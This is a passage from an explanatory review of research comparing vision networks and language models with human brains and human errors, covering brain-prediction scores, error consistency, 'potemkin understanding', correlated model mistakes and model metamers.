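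This last comparison probably understates what context contributes. BERT received only the current sentence, 15 words on average, while the listeners had heard the story up to that point. The book's grammar and plot are also simple. When the researchers compared BERT's last layer with its input vectors, which do not depend on context, the last layer explained additional brain activity in 46 regions and the input vectors in none. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model and the brain may represent some of the same structure in language, but that brain scores do not establish that they compute it by the same steps.

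A different test is whether language models predict the parts of the brain that respond to a concept in whatever form it arrives. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used an experiment from the Pereira2018 collection that the re-analysis did not cover. In it, 17 people thought about 180 concepts, from "table" and "bird" to "willingly". Each concept appeared in sentences, in clouds of related words and in labelled pictures. For every voxel, the researchers listed the average response to each concept in each format and measured how well the three lists agreed:

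C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)]

A voxel that responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in all three formats (sentences, word clouds and pictures) has a high consistency score, C. Across 360 areas of the cortex, those with more consistent voxels were also easier to predict from the activity of 15 language and vision-language models. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. For pictures it was only 0.17, because the models predicted some visual areas well even though those areas did not respond consistently to concepts. In a visual region on the underside of the temporal lobe, consistency was associated with better prediction, but sensitivity to language was not.

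Nearness in time is unlikely to explain this trend, because the concepts appeared in random order and a language model's vectors hold no record of when an item was on the screen. Cleaner recordings from consistent voxels do not seem to be the whole explanation either, since the trend held after a correction for noise. However, the concept's name was highlighted on the screen in all three formats, including with the pictures, so a voxel that responded to the printed word itself would also look consistent. Adding images to the comparison did bring the vision-language models closer to the region on the underside of the temporal lobe. This suggests that the region responds to more than print, although averaging over more recordings could also have improved the match.

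This result is more direct evidence for shared concepts than most brain scores, because sentence length or position in a passage can't explain why a voxel responds consistently across formats. But it doesn't support convergence, because larger models in the same family matched the geometry of these regions no more closely than smaller ones.

### Whether alignment grows with capability

Other studies do report such growth, including *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. In a much bigger survey, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The photographs had captions, so the language models could be included. Language models that scored higher on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests matched the brain recordings more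 closely, with a correlation of 0.89. For vision models, the correlation between alignment and accuracy in naming objects was 0.53. The researchers also followed some models through training and found that alignment rose before performance did.

The language result is hard to interpret because the survey measured alignment with CKA, whose chance level rises with the number of neurons. More capable language models are usually larger, so size could explain some of the correlation. The models' scores also followed almost the same pattern in each person, with correlations between people of 0.997 or more for language models. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of universal principles, but it would also be expected if the scores depended mostly on properties of the models. Rerunning the survey with shuffled pairings would help to decide between these explanations.

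Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, avoided this problem by not using the models' internal activity. They recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin and of 22 people listening to the recordings. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions of meaning, such as space, emotion and animacy. The researchers estimated how the speaker's brain activity followed each dimension and used this to predict the listeners' activity. A dimension that improves the prediction is plausibly part of the meaning that passed from speaker to listener.

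The models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity as well as the human ratings did, but the individual dimensions contributed differently. The models that Hong and colleagues ranked as larger came closer to the human organisation, which they describe as selective convergence because it held for only some dimensions. The weak point is the size ranking, which relies on outside estimates because OpenAI has not published the figures for its models. DeepSeek-v3, which they ranked second smallest of the five, also overlapped with the human ratings about as much as the largest model, GPT-4.1. Only GPT-3.5, the smallest, clearly lagged on most measures.

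### Vision networks and the monkey brain

Vision research has the longest record of tests for convergence. About a year after AlexNet, the network that started the current wave of deep learning, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to images much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in object recognition. More accurate networks predicted these responses better, and many researchers expected progress in computer vision to keep producing better models of the brain.

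Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report results from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings. The best predictions improved as networks became more accurate, until networks named about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet correctly. Those networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

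The researchers found the same turn in recordings from monkeys that looked at different points of each image in succession. About 30% of the networks in this test matched human accuracy. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpassed human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses only as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network. The researchers also split the networks into a less accurate and a more accurate group and checked which features went with better predictions. Accuracy and the amount of training data did in the less accurate group, but none of the features they tested did in the more accurate group, including size and architecture.

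One likely reason is that the most accurate networks use different cues from people. The researchers had people play an online game in which they highlighted the parts of a picture that help to identify the object. They also mapped which pixels most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, their maps became more similar to the human ones, up to a network whose maps captured about half of the variation in them. Networks more accurate than that one relied increasingly on features such as background textures and watermarks.

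An earlier study by Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested whether training could reverse the trend. They added a term to the training objective that penalises a network for attending to the wrong places:

total loss = classification error + λ × (mismatch between the network's map and the human map)

Six networks trained this way predicted the responses of neurons in two monkeys significantly better than the best of 135 ordinary networks, and they still recognised objects well. The six used standard architectures, so the earlier mismatch came mostly from what the ordinary networks had learned. The units in the ordinary networks that best matched the neurons had responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and things associated with faces.

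The evidence for the downturn has limits. The recordings in the 2023 study came from areas selected for their response to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 images. The trend lines on Brain-Score follow the best networks at each level of accuracy, so they show how well a network of that accuracy can score, not how well a typical one does. Shen and colleagues also report that, in vision, alignment kept rising among the strongest networks. Their overall correlation of 0.53 across 594 networks could not show this alone, because the many weak networks would dominate it and could hide a late decline. They used human fMRI and CKA, while the two Linsley studies used monkey neurons and regression, and either difference could account for the conflict. Single-neuron recordings are a more direct measurement than fMRI, and the neural results agree with the maps of human attention, so a late divergence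 is more plausible than a continued rise.

### What language models fail to predict

The same kind of comparison can show where a language model and the brain differ. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 XL to predict MEG recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. They held out continuous stretches of text and measured the prediction error for each word.

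The researchers then ranked the sentences by prediction error. A language model compared samples from the 100 worst-predicted and 100 best-predicted sentences and proposed ways the two groups differed, and a second model checked each proposal on other sentences. The leading proposals concerned social and emotional content and physical interaction with the surroundings. The researchers found the same themes when they repeated the procedure with a person who listened to true stories told on stage. Ten volunteers who compared pairs of sentences also found that the leading proposals fitted the badly predicted sentences better than the weakest proposals did.

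At least part of the gap between GPT-2 XL's predictions and the brain recordings reflects knowledge that the model lacked. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of the model further on multiple-choice questions about people's feelings, and another on questions about everyday physical tasks. Both copies predicted the recordings better from about 50 to 300 milliseconds after each word appeared. The first copy improved most on social words and the second on words about the physical world, each within a short window around 200 milliseconds. Emotional sentences may also provoke stronger brain responses, which leave larger errors even if the model represents emotion well, but stronger responses alone would not produce this pattern.

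The MEG results of Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap seen in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, closes unevenly as models grow. Their models were much more capable but still differed most from the human ratings on animacy, emotion and socialness. Emotion overlapped least with the human ratings, and its overlap did not increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. These three dimensions would also matter most if developers hoped to take a concept such as cruelty directly from a model.

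### Alignment as overlap of constraints

Capability alone does not explain this mixture of results. The Umwelt hypothesis, proposed in 2026, applies von Uexküll's idea of an animal's own perceived world to representational alignment in general. It holds that systems develop similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. The Platonic representation hypothesis implies that two systems should become more alike as both improve. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, a model becomes more like people as it improves only if it improves under constraints that people also face.

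That fits the vision results well. Up to a point, a network could become more accurate only by getting better at finding the object in the picture, which a monkey also has to do. Some of the later gains came from cues that help with internet photographs but are useless to a monkey. When the Linsley group added a human constraint to the training, the match improved again. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is similar, since questions about people's feelings require the model to do something human readers do constantly.

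The hypothesis that shared constraints produce similar representations fits the MEG ratings less neatly. A system with no body should differ from people most on perception and movement, yet Hong and colleagues found the strongest divergences on emotion, animacy and socialness. One possible explanation is that text describes sights and actions in detail but conveys social life less completely. But that explanation comes after the result, and researchers could explain almost any score by pointing to some shared or missing constraint. To make the hypothesis testable, they would need to say how much two systems' constraints overlap before measuring how alike their representations are.

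## Language-model failures that people do not make

Brain scores average over thousands of words, so a language model can score well and still make errors that no person would. Comparing its answers with people's is a more direct way to find these errors, because people and models can take the same test.

A non-human failure is a systematic error that people who have the concept being tested do not make. Someone who never learned that second cousins share great-grandparents but not grandparents lacks knowledge, and telling them the definition fixes the error. Someone who knows the definition but miscounts the generations has made a slip, and would probably get it right on another day. A human-like bias is systematic, but people who have the concept show it too. For example, many of them might call any distant cousin a second cousin.

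To call a failure non-human, a researcher has to show that the model still fails when it has the relevant knowledge and is asked more than once, and that people who have the concept don't fail in the same way. Most of the evidence on language models covers only part of this, and a human comparison group is missing most often.

### Whether two systems fail on the same questions

Researchers often compare mistakes by error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, introduced for comparing image-recognition networks with people. It uses a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa:

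κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of a test correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both systems get exactly the same questions right and wrong.

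Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, κ is the probability that one copies the other's result instead of answering independently. In the example, the model would copy the person on half of the questions and match by chance on 68% of the rest, which again gives 84% agreement.

This reading doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. A person who gets 60% right and a model that gets 95% right can agree on at most 65% of the questions, and they would agree on 59% by chance alone, so κ can't exceed about 0.15. If the model makes no mistakes, κ is 0 whatever the person does. As models improve, a low score may therefore mean only that they are more accurate than people. The score is also noisy, with a 95% confidence interval that spans about 0.2 for 400 questions.

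The gap between people and networks is roughly that size in the best-known vision data, from a 2021 study in which Geirhos and colleagues showed distorted photographs to people and 52 networks. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals, people still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, but most networks could not be distinguished from their neighbours in the ranking. Part of the gap was also expected, because the people were closer to one another in accuracy than the networks were to them.

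In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the same search tool to answer questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents, and both got about 82% right. Their κ was only 0.24, while pairs of models with similar accuracy reached about 0.43. People correctly answered 54 questions that the model missed, and the model correctly answered 53 that people missed.

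These figures suggest that models resemble one another more than they resemble people, but are weak evidence about concepts. In 64% of the failures that only people made, people found the right page but took the wrong answer from it, which the researchers attributed to lapses in attention from fatigue. Another system would not be expected to repeat such slips. The test also had only 500 questions, so by Klein and colleagues' estimates the uncertainty is nearly as wide as the gap between 0.24 and 0.43.

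A model can also do worse on the items that people find difficult and still far outperform people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people had solved. The open model Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the items where all three human judgements were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items where all three were wrong. The researchers checked these items by hand and found no single cause.

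### Potemkin understanding

Error consistency shows where each system makes mistakes, but not whether it has misunderstood anything. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, approached that question by asking why exams work for people. An exam on haikus tests a tiny fraction of what someone could do with the concept, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand haikus in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every example, so one well-chosen question exposes it.

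They state this formally. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

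No person can answer every question in the keystone set S correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If F_l contains an interpretation that isn't in F_h, a model may answer every question in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story about Grigory Potemkin.

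Suppose a test has three questions: how many syllables each line of a haiku has, whether a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables is a haiku, and whether one with lines of 5, 8 and 5 is. Someone who understands haikus answers "5-7-5, yes, no". Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables answers "5-8-5, no, yes". If these are the only two human interpretations, the first question is a keystone. A model that answers "5-7-5, yes, yes" answers the keystone correctly but interprets haikus in a way that neither person does.

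An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model if the model's possible interpretations of a concept (F_l) are the same as people's (F_h), or at least all included among them. Without that assumption, a model's 95% on one set of exam questions is good reason to expect about 95% on similar exam questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can do anything else with the concepts.

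To test the assumption, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. The models then had three kinds of task:

- Classification: the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled 40 Reddit posts for psychological biases.
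- Generation: the model produced an instance under constraints, such as a game with a given number of players in which one particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- Editing: the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. It might have to fill a gap in a haiku, for example.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gives 50% on classification, so the researchers doubled the error rate there to make guessing score 1. They also ran two automated tests and doubled those scores as well. In the first, which gives the incoherence score, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged which it was. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote new questions on the same concept, answered them, and graded its own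 answers.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Incoherence | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
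| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, so the failures rarely came from not knowing what a term means. The classification figures are doubled error rates, so 0.55 means that models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The figures for generation and editing are ordinary error rates.

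Mancoridis and colleagues discuss the objection that a definition may be too easy a keystone, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. They therefore simulated tougher keystones, which also required several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed could correctly answer ten more questions about using the concept. Adding questions to the keystone helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a harsh standard, because a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly would manage it only about 35% of the time.

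The other objection is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers reply with examples of errors they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is the weakest part of the case, since the definition of a potemkin depends on what people do and a few examples can't establish a human error rate. For example, people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with a behavioural scientist about whether someone on Reddit is committing it.

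The self-grading test has a similar problem. The researchers call its result a lower bound, reasoning that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either error would reveal a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Plenty of people who can define a third cousin would make a mistake on the same question, so this could be a slip rather than a misunderstanding.

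The two automated tests also rank the models very differently. Gemini-2.0 has one of the lowest incoherence scores and the highest self-grading rate, while Claude-3.5 is among the worst on the first test and the best on the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's grasp of concepts is, their rankings should be more similar.

The most convincing cases are those in which one model contradicts itself about something simple. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly judged that the line didn't rhyme. A person might write the bad line but would normally notice before handing it in. GPT-4o had the information it needed, so it seems to have failed to use the concept while writing. If so, models that reason at length before answering should do better. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, had a lower incoherence score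 than V3 (0.04 against 0.13) and a slightly lower failure rate in classification, but it did worse at editing.

All of these models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) reverses the task by giving models falsified definitions and checking whether they detect the errors. Every model tested missed the same 69 falsified definitions.

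Reasoning did not reliably help there either. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one of the other models had rejected. For example, one definition had lost the phrase "in a primary element", so it no longer specified where a failure had to occur for a standby element to take over. The researchers suggest that reasoning models, and perhaps very large models in general, have enough knowledge to fill in the missing words and so miss the gap. In other cases, a model described the flaw in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway, which looks like a newer form of the gap between explaining and applying. Readers who know a subject also fill in missing words, so only the cases in which a model described the flaw and ignored it look clearly unlike a person's mistake.

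### Mistakes that people make too

The potemkin argument assumes that models' misunderstandings differ from people's, and some studies have compared the two. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of students' answers. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the model. Picking one of the three wrong options at random would match the students' most common wrong answer 33% of the time.

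The resemblance is limited, and part of it comes from the format. Test writers include wrong options because they tempt students, and a model that only rules out the least plausible option will beat 33%. The probabilities that models gave to wrong answers correlated with the students' choices at 0.28 to 0.37 when the model saw all the options and picked a letter, but only at 0.13 to 0.18 when it scored each answer's text on its own.

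*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule behind each mistake on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

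This worked for about half of the wrong answers tested, both those from more than 1,700 people and those from reasoning models. On the main set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5% when the same procedure aimed at correct answers. About a fifth of the human errors that the method reproduced came from rules that fit some of the examples but failed on others. In one puzzle, people selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Models also oversimplified, accepted partial explanations and relied on the wrong features, to a degree that varied with their reasoning effort.

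These biases are human-like, which weakens the idea that models misunderstand in entirely alien ways. But a search that starts from the correct program will mostly find errors close to it, whether people or models made them. People and models may differ in the half of the errors that the method could not reproduce.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems and found similar inconsistencies in both, including on pairs of prompts that differed by one word. A model's sensitivity to wording is therefore a non-human failure only if people lack that kind of sensitivity.

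### Reversed facts, reworded questions and the answer "no"

The reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described in 2023, is the best-known failure that earlier models show and people do not. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a fictional person being the composer of a fictional piece of music. The models then could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

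People also recall things better in the direction in which they learned them, which is why the alphabet is hard to recite backwards, but a total failure to answer the reversed question is much stranger. The models could still infer "B is A's child" from "A is B's mother" when the fact was in the prompt, so the reversal curse concerned how training stores facts more than the concept of a parent. The figures also describe models that are now several generations old, so they can't settle what current models do.

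Similarity judgements can also depend on how one asks for them. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two tasks using the same 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it, and over 313 rounds it compared that noun with every other one. In the free-association task, the model named five words that went with a noun, 126 times for each noun. The researchers built a table of word similarities from each task and compared both with the geometry of the model's activation vectors. The forced-choice table matched that geometry substantially better.

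Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Forced choice gives a result for every pair of nouns, while free associations range over an open vocabulary and rarely overlap between cues. The two tables may therefore reflect the same structure, with the forced-choice table showing it more clearly. Psychologists also use both tasks on people, whose results need not match either, so the difference doesn't count as a non-human failure. But the choice of task can change the result of a comparison between human and model similarity judgements.

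A bias in moral judgement is a better example of a failure that people do not make. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave people and chat models moral dilemmas worded in opposite ways, and found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" to either wording. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I stay silent about my colleague?", which gives opposite advice on the same choice. The human participants did not show this bias.

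The same experiments also found that the models exaggerated a human bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. People do not share the "no" bias, although both biases pushed the models towards advising against action. A comparison with models that had not been fine-tuned into chatbots suggested that the biases came mostly from the fine-tuning. If so, the "no" bias reflects how companies train models to answer more than the moral concepts the models learned from text. The study predates current models, and it would have to be repeated on them to show how much of the bias remains.

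### Wrong answers that models share

If separately trained models are converging, they might also converge on mistakes. Error consistency is a poor test of this because it treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

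Part of the agreement comes from shared origins. On the larger leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation of accuracy, more than twice the effect of sharing a developer there.

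Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted the error-consistency formula so that it also distinguishes between wrong answers. In their version, c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. For questions with m options, the chance level becomes

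c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. Take the two systems from the earlier example, each 80% accurate and both wrong on 12% of the questions. With four options and fully confident answers, c_exp is about 0.65. If the two always choose the same wrong option, the new score is 0.54. If they never do, it is 0.19. Ordinary error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

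Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group, so that shared ancestry would not produce the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be the shared geometry of language models' representations, which lets researchers translate one model's vectors into another's.

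*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a legal test. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote among them got 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%).

None of this shows that the shared mistakes are non-human. Students share wrong answers too, and Liu and colleagues found that models often pick the ones students prefer. Some of the trend with accuracy may also come from errors in the tests' answer keys. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve. To show that models are converging on something that isn't human, a study needs human judgements on the same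 items.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) had people and language models score answers to riddles from many cultures. Individual models agreed with the human scorers about as well as the scorers agreed with each other, with κ around 0.8. However, the models' errors were not independent, and the models shared about two-thirds of them. The model judges unanimously accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Individual judges also rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people considered valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of those that people labelled correct. Because these rejection rates are for single judges, the clearest sign that models err together where people do not is the wrong answers they all accepted.

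## Systems that pass one test and fail the other

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that either compared representations or counted errors. If one study finds human-like representations and another finds strange mistakes, the results may differ because the studies used different models. A few experiments avoid this problem by applying both tests to the same system. The most thorough one used model metamers, the noise images that Feather and colleagues matched to photographs.

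### Making and testing model metamers

To make a metamer, the researchers passed a photograph through a network and recorded the activations of one layer, A. They then passed an image of random noise through the same network, recorded the same layer's activations, A′, and calculated the mismatch:

mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

An algorithm calculated which small change to the pixels would reduce the mismatch, made that change, and repeated the process 24,000 times. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights, this procedure changed only the image.

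An image's activations never match the photograph's exactly, so Feather and colleagues used an image only if the match was far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give both images the same label.

If a network discards the same information as human vision, then people should see the same kind of object in two images that produce nearly the same response in one of its layers. The researchers asked people only what each image showed, which is an easier test to pass than requiring the two images to look identical. They chose it because a network that learned only to name objects may reasonably ignore details that people notice, such as the differences between two photographs of bears.

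The test used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Online volunteers saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that cut short further processing, and then chose one of 16 icons from a grid. Each volunteer saw either the original or a single metamer of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original. Guessing would give about 6% correct. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people were right about 89% of the time on ordinary photographs.

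People recognised the metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones, while the networks' accuracy stayed high. People's mistakes on late-layer metamers had no reliable pattern, so the images did not look like some other object. This was true of all five vision networks, three near the top of the brain-prediction benchmark and two ranked 11th and 59th. Five newer networks trained on larger datasets did no better, and neither did two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to people trying to identify a spoken word.

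Feather and colleagues also tested whether the cause was learning from category labels, which children rarely get in such numbers. Networks that learned without labels, by treating different crops of one photograph as alike, produced equally unrecognisable metamers in their final layers. The researchers then tested whether networks rely too much on texture, but training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks pay more attention to shape, did not help either. The images became somewhat more recognisable when the algorithm was made to prefer smooth images. But this preference adds information about natural images that did not come from the network, which defeats the purpose of the test.

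### What improves the metamers

The most effective repair was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a network's training data with their correct labels. These are images deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies them but people barely notice the change. All the adversarially trained vision networks had more recognisable metamers than ordinary networks did. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised these networks' late-layer metamers less well than photographs, and they chose among only 16 categories, which makes badly distorted images seem more recognisable than they are.

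Something in adversarial training seems to make a network's metamers more recognisable. But a more robust network, meaning one that better withstands adversarial examples, does not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both measures than the rest. In a separate set of 25 networks that had all gone through adversarial training, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099).

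One modified version of AlexNet filters out fine detail before it reduces an image's resolution, and another begins with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust, but people recognised the first version's metamers much better, so the version that copied the brain more directly had less human-like invariances.

Brain scores were no better as a guide. The researchers compared each vision network's metamer results with its scores for four visual areas of the monkey brain, and no correlation was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For 17 speech networks and recordings from the whole human auditory cortex, the correlation was −0.06. It was 0.58 in the region most responsive to speech, but this was not significant after correction. These results show that a high brain score can't substitute for the metamer test, but they are not strong evidence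 that the two measures are unrelated. The vision networks had similar brain scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and a modest relationship could be missed in samples of 17 or 26 networks.

### Whether networks share their invariances

If separately trained networks are converging, each should recognise the others' metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this and found that other networks mostly failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers. They did better with the metamers of adversarially trained networks, and the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised.

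This limits the claim of convergence, because networks that agree on photographs can still differ in which variations they ignore. It also makes the failures less alien than they first seem. Most of what separates an ordinary network from people also separates it from other networks, whereas networks that all accepted one another's noise images would share a concept of "bear" that people lack. This suggests that adversarial training works by removing these network-specific quirks.

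Individual people might have similar quirks. Nobody can check directly, because making a metamer requires a complete record of a system's responses and a way to calculate how they change with the input. The researchers mainly reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the quirks in networks, so they aren't inevitable in a recognition system.

They also suggest that brains may not discard information the way these networks do. A brain could represent an object's identity and orientation along separate directions and read off whichever it needs. A network trained on only one task is under no pressure to keep information that the task doesn't require. If so, training on several tasks at once should help, as Huh and colleagues' argument about multitask scaling would also imply.

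The metamer test can show that a network ignores differences that matter to people, but not that it can recognise anything. A system that copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamers would be the photographs themselves.

### Matching several networks at once

If the quirks belong to individual networks, an image made to work across several networks should contain fewer of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using an algorithm that adjusts one image until several networks each respond to it as they do to a given photograph. The algorithm switches between networks every few steps.

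Groups of convolutional networks, an older type that processes an image in small overlapping patches, produced late-layer metamers with recognisable objects. The pictures were especially clear when the networks were adversarially trained. On average, networks recognised about 42% of late-layer metamers, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of ordinary vision transformers still produced unrecognisable images. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified.

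Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks instead of volunteers. They relied on the earlier finding that networks and people recognise the same metamers, but that finding came from metamers made with one network at a time. Matching several networks removes the quirks of each but would keep any they all share, and another network with the same quirk would still recognise the image. The result therefore supports the idea that convolutional networks have a common core, but researchers would need to show the images to people under controlled conditions to establish that the core is human-like.

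### Adversarial examples as a mismatch between concepts

Metamers and adversarial examples expose opposite disagreements. Let h(x) be the label people give to an image x, and f(x) the label a network gives it. Unrecognisable metamers and adversarial examples then satisfy these conditions:

| Kind of image | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognisable metamer x′ of photograph x | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |
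| Adversarial example x′ of photograph x | h(x′) = h(x) | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |

In the first case the network's category includes images that people would leave out, and in the second it leaves out images that people would include. A network can therefore improve in one respect but not the other, as the weak correlation among the robust networks suggests.

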